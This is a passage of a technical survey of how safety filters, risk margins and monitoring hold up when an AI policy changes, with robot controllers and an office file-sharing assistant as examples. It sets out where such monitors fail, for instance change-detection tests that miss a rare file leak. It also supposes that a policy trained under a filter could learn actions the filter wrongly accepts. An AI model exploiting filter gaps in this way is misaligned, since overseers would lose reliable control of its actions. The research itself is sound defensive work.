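The developer must be able to check that a new policy belongs to the class before deploying it. A class defined as "policies that behave like the old one" doesn't allow this check. The developer could instead use, for example, the class of steering policies whose commands stay within 0.02 radians of the surrogate's, because software can enforce that limit by clipping any command that exceeds it.

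Membership must also limit how much the surrogate underestimates risk in every reachable state, and that limit must stay small over the whole horizon. A fixed error per step adds up, so the designer needs either a short horizon or a system in which contraction shrinks earlier errors. Finally, the limit must cover actions the surrogate never takes, such as a background job that the small model gives zero probability.

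A cap on probability ratios meets these conditions over a short horizon. Suppose the environment model is exact and the serving software keeps every action at most 1.05 times as likely as under the surrogate. The ratio bound then limits the true risk over 20 steps to 2.65 times the predicted risk, so a filter with a 5 percent risk limit can accept predictions up to about 1.9 percent. This holds for every policy subject to the cap. But if each step is a token, 20 steps may not cover one long shell command, and such a tight cap forces the new assistant to write almost exactly like the small model.

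### What remains when the filter certifies a fallback

With fallback certification, the margin has to cover a different error. Let b(s, a) be the true probability that the fallback fails after action a in state s, and b̂(s, a) the predicted probability. The margin is the largest value of b(s, a) − b̂(s, a) over the reachable states and actions. The policy affects this margin only by determining which states and actions are reachable. If the designer includes every state that any policy could reach, the margin does not depend on the policy.

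The condition still depends on the environment. If the payroll filter's fallback is to revoke public links, the designer has to know that revoking works for every folder and every kind of link. A new assistant that sends files by email reaches states where this fallback fails because there is no link to revoke.

### Bounding the environment for every action

Robotics researchers have tried to measure the environment's error once, for all controllers. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) used a single number to express the gap between a real system and a simple model of it, such as a four-legged robot modeled as a unicycle. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2024) replaced the number with a simulation-gap function, which gives a separate bound for each state and input. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation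 Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) represented that function with a neural network.

These functions assumed a simulator without randomness. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, allow for random variation. For a small wheeled robot, they took a grid of states and applied each of 441 combinations of forward and turning speed to both the simple model and a detailed simulator. They repeated each simulator run 1,000 times to estimate the average result. The bound for state x and input u is

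γ(x, u) = fitted gap + L · ε + δ,

where L limits how quickly the quantities in the calculation change between states, ε is the largest distance to a grid point, and δ allows for sampling error. A new controller that chooses from the same 441 inputs needs no new measurement.

A controller built with the earlier, deterministic gap function collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point. The controller built with the new function had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

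The formal result is weaker than that suggests. It bounds only the average next state, so a single run can deviate further. The "real" system was a simulator too. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and input at a time, so the stated confidence of about 96 percent doesn't cover all of them at once. The bound is also loose, since it allows a position error of about 0.11 per step when the robot can travel at most 0.01 in that time.

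A designer could use the same idea in the payroll filter without needing distances between states. If the file system has 40 relevant combinations of sharing settings and the assistant is allowed six kinds of command, a tester can try all 240 pairs in a sandbox. The results would apply to any assistant limited to those commands, provided the 40 combinations capture everything that affects the outcome.

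### New constraints, instructions and robot bodies

Several recent filters can be reused when something changes, but not always when the policy does. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) allows the constraint to change. A user supplies an image of an unwanted outcome, such as sweets swept into one corner of a table, and the filter keeps the robot away from situations that resemble it. The filter is trained with images from the world model's data as possible constraints, so a single filter learns a fallback for all of them.

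In a simulated driving task with 50 different constraint images, AnySafe classified 96.6 percent of safe states correctly but classified 8.2 percent of unsafe states as safe. When the car started where it could in principle stay safe, AnySafe's fallback kept it safe 92.4 percent of the time, about the same as a filter trained for one constraint (90.8 percent). On a real robot arm, AnySafe detected a forbidden region between the regions covered by two fixed filters, both of which missed it.

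AnySafe also allows the task policy to change, because it evaluates its own fallback. In the hardware tests, a person steered the arm. But the conformal guarantee covers only the score that compares the current situation with the image. Agrawal and colleagues apply the resulting threshold to the learned safety value and assume its errors are small. They also limit their claim to images the world model saw in training.

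*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) specifies the constraint in words, such as "avoid the milk box". In a simulated grasping task, the unfiltered robot hit a forbidden object in 76 percent of episodes. One general filter reduced this to 46 percent, while a set of filters trained for single objects reduced it to 56 percent. In a wiping task, the general filter did worse, with collisions in 72 percent of episodes compared with 58 percent for the single-object filters.

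To test transfer, Tabbara and colleagues replaced the objects with ones the filter had never seen and drove the robot towards the forbidden object. The collision rate rose from 26 to 52 percent in the grasping task and from 38 to 56 percent in the wiping task. A margin based on the familiar objects would have been far too small. The filter offers no guarantee, and it handles only the types of constraint it was trained on.

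In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) share the prediction model across different robot bodies but not the safety check. The learned model ranks candidate actions by predicted progress and risk. Separate fixed rules then reject any action that breaks the robot's own limits, including its stopping distance. Zhong and colleagues argue that a model trained on several robots would interpolate between their stopping distances, which is dangerous. Each new robot therefore needs its own specification, and its safe stop must be verified separately.

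In 600 simulated episodes per version, collisions fell from 18 percent with the policy alone to 4 percent with the rules and 3 percent with both rules and ranking. All of these episodes came from one benchmark. Zhong and colleagues have not yet run the planned test on several bodies, so the argument for transfer is based on the design.

### Policies trained with the filter in place

A developer can also adapt the new policy to the old filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a safety filter for a four-legged robot, then trained the task policy in a simulator where the filter corrected every action. They kept the same filter in deployment. In the test game, two robots compete to reach a line, and a robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

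Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter costs nothing in competitiveness when both players restrict themselves to safe actions. A perfect filter would also keep any policy safe, so their comparison with other policies shows how far a learned filter falls short. They added the same filter to four policies that had trained without it:

| Game | Safe episodes, policy trained with the filter | Safe episodes, filter added afterwards |
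|---|---|---|
| Both robots attack | 90.0% | 84.3% to 91.5% |
| One attacks, one defends | 87.9% | 69.1% to 76.6% |

In the second game, the robots that received the filter afterwards had at least about twice as many unsafe episodes. Three of the four also won less often than without it, and one robot's win rate fell from 68 to 46 percent. So the filter's reliability depended on the policy, even though its design does not assume a particular one. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results to policies that repeatedly propose unsafe actions and force the filter to intervene.

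A policy trained with the filter and rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to use actions that the filter wrongly accepts. In the game, training discourages this because a violation means an immediate loss. An office assistant would not be penalized for a leak that nobody notices during training.

### Calibrating a new policy against a safe old one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit how far the new policy may move from one whose risk is already acceptable. Let π₀ be the old policy and π₁ the new one. The system samples from

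π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π₁(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)),

where x is the context and β is the cap. A small β gives nearly the old policy and a large one nearly the new policy.

Suppose the old assistant creates a public link with probability 0.01 and otherwise shares the file internally, while the new one creates the link with probability 0.08. With β = 2, the link's weight falls from 0.08 to 0.02 and the weight of internal sharing stays at 0.92. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the link a probability of 0.021. The software can do this by rejecting three quarters of the new assistant's proposals to create a link and sampling again after each rejection.

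The method chooses β from the old policy's recorded actions. It starts with the smallest cap, reweights the recorded harms to estimate the risk at that cap, and adds a worst-case allowance for the next case. It then raises β, stopping before the estimate exceeds the limit α. Estimating the risk of every cap and taking the largest one that appears safe would favour caps whose risk is underestimated, just as a filter that picks the candidate action with the lowest predicted risk favours actions whose risk is underestimated.

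If harm is scored from 0 to 1 and α is at most 0.5, the expected harm is at most

α + (1 − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on any single recorded case. With α = 5 percent and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9 percent. The theorem assumes exact weights, which the software can only approximate.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic design problem that imitates molecular engineering. Without the cap, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon became infeasible. The cap kept that rate under control, and with moderate limits the search found slightly better sequences.

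With this method, an assistant's developer can enforce class membership and needs no surrogate. But the guarantee is an average over contexts, so it may allow a high risk in a rare one. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the mix of contexts stays stable and that each policy gives some probability to everything the other can do. If a leak takes several commands, the cap would have to apply to the whole sequence. Probability ratios multiply along a sequence, so the cap would probably reject most of what the new assistant writes.

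The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, which widens a robot's margin in proportion to the change in its commands, also starts from a policy known to be safe, and it needs new data before each update. With a permitted miss rate of 10 percent and 99 percent confidence, their formula requires at least 231 episodes per update. Over ten updates, the overall confidence could fall to 90 percent.

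| Method | What can change | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sangeerth and colleagues | The controller | The environment and the list of inputs |
| Agrawal and colleagues | The constraint and the task policy | The robot, its surroundings and the range of images |
| Tabbara and colleagues | The object named in the instruction, with a large loss of reliability | The type of constraint |
| Zhong and colleagues | The robot body, for prediction only | Nothing carries over for safety, so each body needs its own check |
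| Wu and colleagues | The task policy, if it trains with the filter | The filter |
| Prinster and colleagues | The policy, within a calibrated cap | The mix of contexts |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | The robot's plan, in limited steps | The limit on how strongly others react to it |

### Detecting a change during operation

A developer may not know that the policy has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to one model.

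If the system uses speculative decoding, it already records whether the deployed model accepts each token from the small model. Suppose the acceptance rate was 0.92 when the developer set the margin, and the developer wants to know if it has dropped to 0.80. The test keeps a running product that starts at 1 and measures the evidence for a drop:

- a rejected token multiplies it by 0.20/0.08 = 2.5
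- an accepted token multiplies it by 0.80/0.92 = 0.87

The alarm sounds when the product reaches 100. After 100 tokens, the product is about 1,270 with 20 rejections and about 0.004 with 8.

If the rate is still 0.92, the expected multiplier is 0.08 × 2.5 + 0.92 × 0.87 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 percent, however long the test runs. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) and *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) use the same principle to look for hidden statistical marks in text as it appears.

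If the rate has fallen to 0.80, the logarithm of the product grows on average by

0.20 · ln(2.5) + 0.80 · ln(0.87) = 0.0714

per token. Dividing ln(100) = 4.605 by this gives about 65 tokens. The true average is slightly higher because the last rejection usually carries the product past 100.

This calculation assumes independent draws. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), which uses a similar test to tell which of two models predicts text better, warns that long-range dependence in language breaks this assumption. Meng found that acceptance is lower for words such as "wait" and "however", so a passage with many of them could trigger the alarm even if the model hasn't changed. Using one randomly chosen token per session avoids this if the mix of tasks stays the same, but detection then takes about 65 sessions.

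The test also has to start near the time of the change. While the rate is 0.92, the product shrinks, and after 1,000 tokens it is so small that detecting a drop would take nearly 800 extra tokens. The developer should restart the test at every known update. For unannounced changes, the software can reset the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With these resets, the 1 percent limit no longer applies, and a threshold of 100 guarantees only that false alarms are at least 100 tokens apart on average. Raising the threshold to a million increases that minimum average to a million tokens and the detection time to about 193 tokens.

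Some providers hide the probabilities that this test needs. Chauvin and colleagues instead look for short inputs on which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost equally likely. With randomness at its minimum, even a tiny change in the model can change which of the two it outputs. On other inputs, one token is clearly the most likely, and a small change has no visible effect. The method sends each random input three times and keeps the inputs that produce different outputs. On most of the commercial services tested, it found suitable inputs with fewer than 1,500 requests, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods with the same level of access.

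### Changes that the tests miss

The acceptance test also counts harmless disagreement, so it may flag a new assistant that writes longer file names but miss one that has started leaking files. If the new assistant creates a public link in one case out of 1,000 where the old one never did, the acceptance rate falls by at most 0.001. Even a test designed to detect a drop from 0.92 to 0.919 would need about 680,000 independent tokens.

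A test designed for a drop to 0.80 can also miss smaller drops. If the true rate stays above about 0.87, the product tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. The rate can also stay at 0.92 while the disagreements shift from wording to harmful commands. No test on ordinary traffic can show what the assistant would do in situations that haven't come up, or whether the file system has started to respond differently.

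Chauvin and colleagues' method is much more sensitive to small changes in the model, but it also doesn't show how those changes affect safety. Detecting a change with either test can therefore give a developer reason to stop trusting a margin, but detecting none doesn't prove that the margin still holds.

### After the alarm

A drop from 0.92 to 0.80 raises the average distance between the assistant and the small model from 0.08 to 0.20 per token. If both rates come from the same texts, the new assistant differs from the old one by between 0.12 and 0.28 per token on average. Multiplying the old margin by 2.5 would be a guess, because the extra disagreement may consist entirely of wording or include a new kind of leak. The developer has to measure the margin again:

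1. **Suspend the old margin.** Until the new measurement is finished, the filter passes only actions from which a certified fallback can recover. A person approves the rest.
2. **Find out what changed.** The developer runs the new assistant on stored texts from before the alarm. If acceptance is back at 0.92, the tasks have probably changed. If it stays at 0.80, the model or its settings have.
3. **Compare risks again.** From each of 59 independently chosen starting points, the new assistant and the small model each write 1,000 continuations in a sandbox. The tester records how far the small model underestimates the rate of harm. Separate tests should provoke the assistant and look for harmful actions that the small model never takes.
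4. **Set the new margin.** The largest of the 59 underestimates gives 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of similar starting points need a larger margin. Sampling noise tends to make this figure too large, which is the safer direction.

Suppose the largest underestimate was 1.5 percentage points before the update and is now 4. With a limit of 5 percent, the filter used to accept predictions up to 3.5 percent and can now accept only those up to 1 percent. It needs about 300 rollouts without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the small model's risk is at most 1 percent.

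If the new underestimate is 5 points or more, even a prediction of zero fails. The developer then has to retrain the small model, use the new assistant itself for the rollouts, or rely on a certified fallback. A usable new margin applies only to this assistant, and the underestimate may still exceed it at up to 5 percent of starting points. The developer must measure again after the next update unless they can show that the new policy belongs to a class the margin already covers.
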